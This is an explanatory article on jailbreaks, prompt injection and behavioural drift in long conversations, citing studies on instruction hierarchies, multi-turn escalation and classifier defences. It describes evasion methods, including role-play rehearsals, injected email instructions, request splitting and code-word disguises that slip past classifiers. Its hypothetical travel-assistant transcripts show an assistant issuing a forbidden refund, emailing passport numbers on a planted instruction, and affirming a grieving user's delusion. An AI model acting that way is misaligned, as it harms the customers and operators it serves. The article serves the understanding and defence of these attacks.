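# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and benign persistent conversation as three sources of unexpected model behaviour

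## What a model is told to do, and what counts as unexpected behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models to hold conversations and use software tools, and other businesses build them into products such as tutors, shopping assistants and mail sorters. Both the developer and the business set rules for the model's behaviour, but models sometimes act outside those rules. This can happen in at least three ways. In a *jailbreak*, a user deliberately gets the model to break a rule. In *prompt injection*, someone else plants an instruction in a web page, file or email that the model reads, and the model may follow it as if it were legitimate. In a *benign persistent conversation*, a user talks with the model at length without trying to make it break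 its rules, and its behaviour can gradually shift until it gives answers it would not have given at the start.

### One stream of text

A hypothetical travel company builds a customer assistant on one of OpenAI's models. With the customer's permission, the assistant can read email, look up bookings, send messages and issue refunds. The company is the model's *operator*, meaning it builds the application and writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. In the system prompt, the company tells the assistant to be friendly, to refund only fares whose conditions allow it, and to share passport details only with the airline on the booking.

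When a customer types a question, the model receives it as part of a longer text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) that holds the system's instructions, the user's messages, the earlier dialogue, any retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. This whole stream is the *context*. Special markers called *role tags* divide it up and record where each part came from. If the model calls a tool, such as the program that fetches mail, the result comes back as more text under a tool tag, and the application runs the model again on the longer stream. By the time the assistant answers a question about a hotel confirmation, its context contains the full text of the hotel's email, whoever wrote it.

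The model is also supposed to have learned in training what each tag means. According to Ye and colleagues, a user tag marks outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. A tool tag marks outside material that the model should use but never obey.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, explains that the application sets the tags, not the model. A customer therefore cannot retag a message, though text that imitates the style of another role can still mislead a model. Tags also record the channel a message came through rather than its author, so if a customer pastes a stranger's email into the chat window without quotation marks, it arrives as the customer's own words. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, software cuts it down to the newest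 and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

### Whose instructions count

Role tags are of little use unless the model gives some roles more weight than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often treated a system prompt as no more important than text from an untrusted stranger. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full operating-system privileges. They proposed an *instruction hierarchy* with system messages at the top, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool results. The model should follow a lower instruction that is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. It should ignore an incompatible instruction, such as a demand to sell a car for one dollar, or refuse if it cannot continue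 while ignoring it.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on examples of both sorts. When an instruction did not fit, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model sometimes refuse or ignore harmless requests.

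Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) wrote the rule as a procedure in *IH-Challenge*. It starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles in order of rank, keeping only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. If a role's instructions would leave no replies, that role is skipped. In symbols, if Cᵢ is the set of replies acceptable to role *i* and Bᵢ is the set still available after it, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that intersection is empty, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, the travel company's fare rule removes every reply that refunds a non-refundable ticket. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the set narrows further. If a customer demands the forbidden refund, no remaining reply would satisfy the demand, so it is ignored.

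Ranking instructions leaves a gap, because a lower instruction is overridden only when it conflicts with a higher one. If the operator had not mentioned passports, an email asking the assistant to forward them would conflict with nothing above it, and the procedure, followed literally, would have the assistant comply. The customer is protected only if the email has no authority to give instructions at all. OpenAI provides for this in the lowest of the six levels on its current list.

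| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example for the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Do not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may lead to distress |
| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules and system messages | Adapt to the user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds the application | Refund only fares that qualify |
| User | The customer | "Summarise this morning's email" |
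| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, attachments, the model's own earlier replies | Anything written in an email |

OpenAI uses "system message" for messages that come from OpenAI itself, so the travel company's system prompt belongs at the developer level despite its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but no change to this order.

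The last row of the table includes the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI tells the model not to let these replies influence how it interprets higher-level principles, which is hard when the model has written much of the conversation. Tool results can gain authority from someone who has it. For example, a programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file, and OpenAI allows the model to do so when the instructions are clearly intended and low in risk.

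Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for its Claude models, uses a looser ranking. It gives Anthropic, operators and users trust in roughly that order but rejects a strict hierarchy. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for a customer but may not direct it to harm the customer. The two companies agree on planted instructions. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not follow them directly.

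Models follow these rankings unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions and found overall compliance between 32.9% and 97.8%. Compliance averaged 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool result interfered with the user's task. In the conflicts between user and system prompt, models did worst at following restrictions on which tools they could call, which matters for assistants that can take actions such as issuing refunds. Each scenario had only one user message, so the figures cannot be applied to long conversations.

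With further training, Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, though its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Current models still perform poorly when two instructions set competing goals, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge something similar about Claude in *Claude’s Constitution*.

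### Off-policy behaviour, mistakes and surprises

*Off-policy behaviour* is behaviour outside what the developer's or operator's rules allow or intend. (The term has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.) The definition includes "or intend" because no set of rules covers every case, and OpenAI asks its models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. But including intent could make the definition too broad, since no operator intends its assistant to make ordinary mistakes, such as giving a wrong departure time.

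OpenAI's list of risks separates execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, from cases where it pursues the wrong objective or obeys an instruction it should have declined. One can therefore tell them apart by asking whether the same act would still be wrong if done flawlessly. If the assistant refunds €460 instead of €640 on a fare that qualifies, the error is a plain mistake, because the flawless version is a correct refund. If the fare does not qualify, the refund is off-policy whatever the sum. Some misunderstandings are off-policy too. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes every file on it, which would be wrong however competently it was done.

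Off-policy behaviour does not require an attacker. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that the Model Spec already discouraged such behaviour, and that OpenAI traced the change partly to a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

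Behaviour can also surprise a user and still follow the rules. Anthropic describes an airline's assistant whose system prompt forbids it to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody mistakes its remarks for a forecast of delays. A customer who asks about a storm will find the refusal odd, but the assistant is following its instructions. In a test case on OpenAI's alignment blog, the operator limits an assistant to one haiku per reply and the user asks for three; the assistant passes only if it writes one. Permitted behaviour can also look like a violation to a reviewer who sees only the reply. In an example from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user who asks for a "roast" may get one, because the request overrides a default against abuse.

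Judging whether a reply was off-policy requires knowing the rules in force on the day it was given. OpenAI extended its section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania only in October 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. It is hard for customers to judge whether a reply was off-policy because OpenAI's models keep the text of an operator's instructions private by default.

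### What a monitoring team can see

The *monitoring team* is the people who review flagged conversations and agent actions and decide what to do about them. They may work for the developer or the operator. Software usually does the initial screening. For example, OpenAI uses automated monitoring to find possible violations of its usage policies, and people review a case before the company refers it to the police.

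The team's clearest evidence is the messages. An operator's staff may see fewer of them than the developer's staff, because OpenAI can insert system messages that the operator does not know about and can withhold the model's private reasoning. Tool logs also record what the assistant did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends logging tool calls, authorisation decisions, the resources an agent opened and unusual sequences of privileged actions. The travel assistant's log would then have an entry for each mailbox it opened, each refund, and each email it sent, with the recipient.

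A *classifier* is a smaller automated system that labels messages, replies or whole conversations and scores how likely they are to be harmful. Some of what it flags will be harmless (*false positives*), and someone has to spend time identifying these. Scores are also useful in aggregate. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags. Account history can show that a customer tried the same request yesterday in other words, or has talked to the assistant every evening for a month.

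A team with access to the model's internals can sometimes also read its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag was present. They ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. On average, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and the user's text a 3% probability. The travel company could not do this because it reaches its model through OpenAI's service. None of the instruments on the list records what a person meant by a message.

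### Three transcripts from the travel assistant

In the refund transcript, a customer with a non-refundable ticket asks for his €640 back, and the assistant explains that the fare does not allow it. He then writes that he trains the company's new staff and wants to rehearse a refund call, with the assistant playing an agent who has a manager's approval. The assistant agrees, and towards the end of the rehearsal it calls the real refund tool and €640 leaves the company's account.

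In the passport transcript, a customer asks an assistant to summarise the morning's five emails. One, apparently from a hotel, confirms a reservation but also includes a paragraph asking automated assistants to forward the guests' passport details to a certain address. The assistant writes a good summary, but it also opens the booking record, copies two passport numbers and emails them to that address. The customer reads the summary and doesn't notice that the numbers were sent.

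In the gate transcript, which is much longer, a recently widowed customer asks about a delayed suitcase, stays to talk, and returns to the same conversation most evenings. Around turn 40 (a *turn* is one user message and its reply), she mentions that her departure gate has changed on four trips in a row. The assistant answers that airports change gates all the time. She keeps coming back to the subject, and by turn 120 the assistant is calling the pattern striking. At turn 200 she writes that airline staff are using the gates to tell her something about her husband. The assistant agrees and helps her work out what the latest change means. She has not tried to get anything forbidden from the assistant, and no third party has added text to the conversation.

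All three outcomes are off-policy. The refund broke the operator's rule on fares. The assistant broke the rule on passports by acting on text that had no authority, and its last reply to the widow broke OpenAI's root-level rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs of this kind. None of these acts would have been acceptable if done more skilfully. In each case, something in the context led the model away from its rules. But the text came from different people with different aims, and a monitoring team can see the text far better than the aims. Are these three kinds of failure, which call for different detectors and responses, or one kind with three causes?

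## What a jailbreak is

A *jailbreak* is a user's deliberate and successful attempt to make a model do something that the user knows or suspects its rules forbid. The staged rehearsal in the refund transcript is an example.

### Testing the definition

The definition specifies a user because other people can also put text in front of a model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls an attack direct when the user submits the malicious prompt instead of planting it in outside content. The passport transcript contains no jailbreak because the customer typed only a request for a summary, and whoever wrote the hotel's email never used the assistant.

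Users often have to guess at the rule, but an attempt to get around a rule they only suspect exists still counts as a jailbreak. Someone who disguises a request presumably expects the model to refuse the undisguised version.

A jailbreak has to be intentional. Suppose the refund customer really did train the company's staff, wanted only to rehearse, and did not expect to receive the €640. The refund would still be against policy, but it would not be a jailbreak because nobody had tried to get round the fare rule, even though the transcript could match that of a deliberate attempt word for word. Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) applies it to models that, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, reason their way past their own safeguards without any adversarial prompting. Under the definition used here, such a failure counts only if the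 user knowingly sought something forbidden.

An attempt that fails is only an attempted jailbreak, because the model has kept to its rules, though a monitoring team may still want to know about it. Success can be hard to judge, because the model may satisfy the disguised request without satisfying the real one. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security, defines success formally. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, and transforms it into P′ = T(P). The model replies with M(P′), and the jailbreak succeeds when Judge(M(P′), P) = true, meaning that the reply fulfils the intent of the *original* prompt. If the assistant had only written a scene in which an imaginary agent approves a refund, it would have answered P′ well, but the jailbreak would have failed because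 the customer would not have received the €640.

Published success rates also depend on who judges the attempts and how many the attacker gets, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* after reviewing 373 studies. A model that resists 99 attempts out of 100 looks safe on average, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

The definition does not mention harm. If a passenger suspects that an airline's assistant has been told not to discuss the weather, and uses a bedtime story to get a forecast out of it, that is a jailbreak, though a trivial one. Xu and colleagues would leave it out because they start from a harmful prompt. In a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic rates a technique as merely "informational" if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. The company does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its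 system prompt. However, a user who goes to great lengths to get something the rules allow, such as a comic "roast", has not jailbroken the model, because it has broken no rule.

Researchers also disagree about which methods count as jailbreaks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes retraining a model on a few examples and writing the first words of its answer for it. Xu and colleagues exclude both, limiting the term to what a user can achieve through prompts.

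### Why safety training can be circumvented

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but rewording a request can be enough to get past the refusal. Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 that researchers still use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises it as two ways in which safety training fails.

One is *competing objectives*. A model has learned to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can get it to put helpfulness ahead of safety, for example by saying that a request is for research or education. The refund customer did something similar by asking the assistant to help with a training exercise.

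The other is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns language and reasoning from enormous amounts of text, so it can handle unusual forms of request. Its safety training uses far less data and may fit only the patterns in that data. The model can then understand a request in an unfamiliar code or format without having learned to refuse it in that form.

More varied safety training should help with mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because a model that gave no weight to helpfulness would be useless. Wallace and colleagues encountered this trade-off when their model began to refuse some harmless requests.

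*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the framing of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same. Its training method pairs 100 plainly harmful requests with disguised versions and teaches the model to give both the same refusal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests the idea that a model can resist techniques individually but still fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

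Later studies have looked for the failure in a model's activations. According to studies reviewed in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), models can already recognise harmful content before safety training, and the training connects that recognition to refusal. A jailbreak could interfere with either the recognition or its connection to refusal. Some jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless in the model's internal representation, and others suppress the signals that accompany refusal.

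*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) supports the idea that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply with it. It compared three ways of altering a model to stop it refusing, two by retraining and one by editing its activations. All three produced almost complete compliance with harmful requests, but the altered models differed in their behaviour and internal workings. The refund customer, however, had no access to the model's internals, and a conversation may not work the same way.

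*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces some jailbreaks to competition between a model's habit of continuing whatever text it receives and its later safety training, which teaches it to decline when continuing would be dangerous. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that explanations of this kind are still hypotheses tied to particular models and experiments. Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks soon. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a model released in June 2026, that it suspects no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them.

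### Seven families of technique

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they influence a model. The taxonomy draws on earlier classifications and on a two-hour exercise in which 48 master's students in Rome each attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English language model. The exercise produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each.

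In *impersonation and fictional scenarios*, the user gives the model a role, a story or an experiment in which its usual rules seem not to apply. The refund rehearsal is an example. *Persuasion* uses the ways people influence one another, including appeals to evidence or authority, flattery, urgency, threats and repetition. In *privilege escalation*, the user claims to be an administrator or tells the model that it is running without restrictions. Both claim a higher place in the instruction hierarchy than a user's messages have.

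*Encoding and obfuscation* changes how a request is written, for instance by misspelling or splitting words, so that it no longer resembles what the safety training covered. Giarrusso and colleagues link this family to mismatched generalisation. *Cognitive overload* buries the request in a long or complicated task, or breaks it into fragments for the model to reassemble. *Goal conflict* gives the model an objective that conflicts with its safety rules. The last family is *data poisoning*. The term usually means corrupting a model's training data, but this taxonomy covers only what a user can put in a prompt.

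Real attempts often mix families. The refund customer combined a fictional scenario with an appeal to authority by giving the imaginary agent a manager's approval. Xu and colleagues also arrive at seven types, but several of theirs describe how an attacker produces the prompt, for example by searching with the model's probability scores or by having another language model write it. Those types help in estimating the resources an attacker needs, but a monitoring team sees only the finished messages and will probably get more from a classification based on what the messages do.

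At FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). These could be combined into more than 100 million variants, even with limits on which could go together. Developers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts, so the team adapted the underlying mechanisms instead of copying published prompts.

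### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that gets the travel assistant to issue one refund is less worrying than one that gets it to issue any refund and disclose any customer's passport number. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak *narrow* when it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour and *universal* when it unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. It also describes minor jailbreaks, which work only on requests that the company's classifiers block as a precaution and that are very unlikely to be harmful. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares universal jailbreaks to master keys because attackers can reuse them with little adaptation.

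Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if its *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour) was above 75% in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak that is universal by this definition may therefore fail in four of the five areas.

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested four models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with expert guidance. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The expert-guided search found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that developers can block common techniques, but not that the last two models have no universal jailbreaks.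 The tests left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, which the researchers describe as powerful but often more expensive.

"Universal" can also suggest that one technique works on many models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed to a 2023 paper on "universal and transferable" attacks and wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with such attacks. Anthropic reports that testers have found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but expects someone eventually will.

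Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks after a dispute over a reported bypass of Fable 5. The scale considers a jailbreak's breadth, how much capability an attacker gains, how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

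### Jailbreaks spread over a conversation

A *multi-turn jailbreak* extends over several turns, so no single message has to look harmful. It is the type of jailbreak most like ordinary conversation, in which people also approach a subject gradually and adjust their questions to the answers they get.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 methods in *SoK*, a separate survey from Xu's, and classified them by how the attacker organises a harmful intent. In their model of a single conversation, the attacker has an objective T. At turn *t*, the attacker writes a message qₜ based on T and the conversation so far, Hₜ₋₁. The model's reply, rₜ, depends only on qₜ and Hₜ₋₁. The message and reply then join the history, so Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. The attacker knows T throughout, but the model and anyone monitoring the conversation must infer it from the messages.

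Attackers can keep T out of view in several ways. In dialogue escalation, they begin with innocent or loosely related questions that make a later request look like a natural next step. In strategy refinement, they keep the same objective but may change their approach when the model resists. Other methods run several related conversations and use what happens in one to steer the rest. An attacker can also split the objective among separate sessions and combine the answers elsewhere. For example, someone trying to trace a traveller might ask about her flight in one session and her hotel in another. Reading the whole conversation usually reveals the intent behind an escalation, but no single conversation reveals the intent behind a split attack. Many methods combine these approaches.

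The model's replies also help the attacker, because each one becomes part of the context for the next. If the model agrees to a small part of a forbidden request, its next reply builds on that concession.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how three downloadable models respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

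For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives for each message from either side, which gave 2,048 conversations from each starting point. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They counted messages from both sides, so their "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply. Long conversations had too many branches to follow, so they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request, up to the model's 51st reply.

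| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one set of branching conversations with Llama, the share of replies that were safe fell from nearly all to about 45% by the sixth reply. The averages in the table show this was typical. Most of the decline came early, but the share was still falling long after most multi-turn tests stop.

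According to Llama Guard, the simulated user's messages generally became safer over the conversation, while the model's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters as well as the latest message, though they do not claim it is the only cause. A harmless-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful aim, and the length of the conversation, the user's requests and the model's earlier concessions all grew together. The results also depend on one classifier and two requests, and do not show what would happen in an equally long conversation with a user who wanted nothing forbidden.

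*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of history more directly. It describes a conversation as having a *state* that each exchange changes, so a model can refuse a request in one state and comply with it in another. Using an assigned role and up to seven turns of follow-up questions, the method got two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give fully prohibited answers to 94.5% and 74% of the test requests, respectively.

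The team then altered the history while keeping the final request the same. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier exchanges or shortened the history. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation or in place of the opening exchange. This is good evidence that earlier turns help to cause the failure. But when the team removed the history altogether, the method still succeeded against Llama-3-8B in more than two-thirds of cases, so the framing of the request accounted for much of the method's success.

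Most of the change also came with the opening role and framing. In the same Llama model, the researchers measured a pattern of activations associated with refusal, which fell from 2.35 for the plain harmful request to 0.13 after one turn and about zero by the third. The later turns kept the model from returning to refusal. The researchers' software replaced refusals in the stored history with neutral text. A customer typing into the travel company's chat window could not do this, so any refusals would stay in the conversation.

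Li, Wulianghai and colleagues asked whether multi-turn jailbreaks work because of how the attacker arranges the messages or just because there are more of them. They compared a direct harmful request, the same request repeated with small changes in wording, and an escalation that began with safe, related topics. The repeated requests and the escalation were similar in length.

| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
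|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition barely improved on asking once, while escalation raised the attack success rate severalfold on the two most resistant models. In a second experiment, on seven mostly older models, the team varied the preparatory questions. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded in 82% of cases when the questions grew steadily more severe, compared with 48% when their order was random and 46% when they were all mild. But random order worked as well as escalation on Mistral, and mild questions worked as well as escalation on two versions of Vicuna.

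The weak effect of repetition seems to conflict with the steep decline that Salmani and Lewis found under persistent pressure. However, the two studies tested different models and measured different things: one counted successful attacks, while the other counted unsafe replies at each point in a conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also had their persistent users retry the request with minor rewording, while Salmani and Lewis used a language model as the user, which could write new follow-ups as the conversation developed. It may have escalated without being told to, as a human user who started with no plan might.

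## Detecting jailbreaks

Few users attempt a jailbreak, and those who do often use words that other people use for harmless reasons. A real staff trainer might have typed the refund customer's exact messages, and a classifier that blocked the customer would also block the trainer. Attackers can also reword a blocked request and try again, while developers can measure a classifier only on attempts that somebody has already collected.

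### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate jailbreak classifier produces mostly false alarms when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations, and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak. A classifier that catches 95% of the jailbreaks and flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations would flag 950 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
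|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 alarms are real, which is under 9%. In general, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of conversations that are jailbreaks, *d* is the share of jailbreaks that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Because *p* is so small, *f* matters much more than *d*. A classifier that caught every jailbreak would raise that share only to 9.1%. One that still missed 5% of jailbreaks but flagged a tenth as many harmless conversations would raise it to 49%.

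The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds to it. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each alarm would need over 900 hours, more than 800 of them for harmless conversations. If the company closed every flagged account, it would shut out about ten innocent customers for each guilty one. Blocking a single reply does much less damage, and software can do it without anyone reading the conversation. A developer can therefore block a reply on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

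### Classifiers on both sides of the model

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed tests of two classifiers that block replies automatically. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful (y = 1) given the tokens so far (t₁ to tₖ). If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply partway through.

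The classifiers learn from a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which the researchers call a constitution (separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which guides the model itself). For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts methods for purifying certain chemicals. A model with no safety training writes example questions and answers for each category, and software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them using known jailbreak methods. The permitted examples help the classifier distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones on the same subject. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate fresh examples.

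The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

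The best attempts mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long replies that scored well because of their length. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed that error.

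The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The team then built a cheaper version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on jailbreak attempts that included methods it had not been trained on.

| | Safety training alone | With the improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals of real conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
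| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

In this second test, the version with the low refusal rate faced only prepared attacks, and nobody was adapting to the classifiers. The best evidence that the method withstands determined attackers therefore comes from a prototype that refused nearly half its traffic. The extra refusals also fell more heavily on users who asked about chemistry. On 10 million conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 38,000 more refusals, nearly four times the number of false alarms in the illustration.

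The input classifier may account for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On a sample of the human attackers' prompts, the attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the prototype's input classifier added, and 0.5% with the output classifier added as well. The 14% rate is much lower than 86% because the attackers had changed the questions so much that even a model with no safety training gave sufficiently detailed answers to only 16% of these prompts.

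### Reading the reply together with the request

Attackers later exploited the fact that each classifier received only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. An attacker can scatter fragments of a request through a long, harmless document so that the input classifier does not recognise it. The attacker can also have the model refer to dangerous substances by harmless names, such as those of food flavourings. The response then seems harmless to the output classifier, because only the prompt reveals what the names stand for.

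Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in plain language, but only 32% under one disguise and 49% under another. The difference between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

Their solution is an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little compute. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

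In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training smooths the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a separate classifier read the text and the system combined the two scores. The two work better together than either does alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

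The team measured security by counting *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost compared with the older classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
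| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and finding only one could be luck.

Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none in the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts then found some using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find.

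Few users would notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, but many of the refusals may still be mistakes. If jailbreaks were as rare as in the illustration, at most one refusal in five could be correct. The travel company cannot read its model's activations, so it could put its own text classifier around the assistant or rely on whatever detection the developer runs.

### Whole conversations and whole accounts

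A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss a multi-turn jailbreak, because the harm may lie in the combination of messages. Near the end of the refund rehearsal, a message telling the agent to go ahead would look routine to anyone who had not read that the fare was non-refundable and that the manager's approval was imaginary. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the simulated attackers' messages looked safer as the model's replies became less safe. People who attacked Anthropic's prototype also tried gradual escalation and broke harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts.

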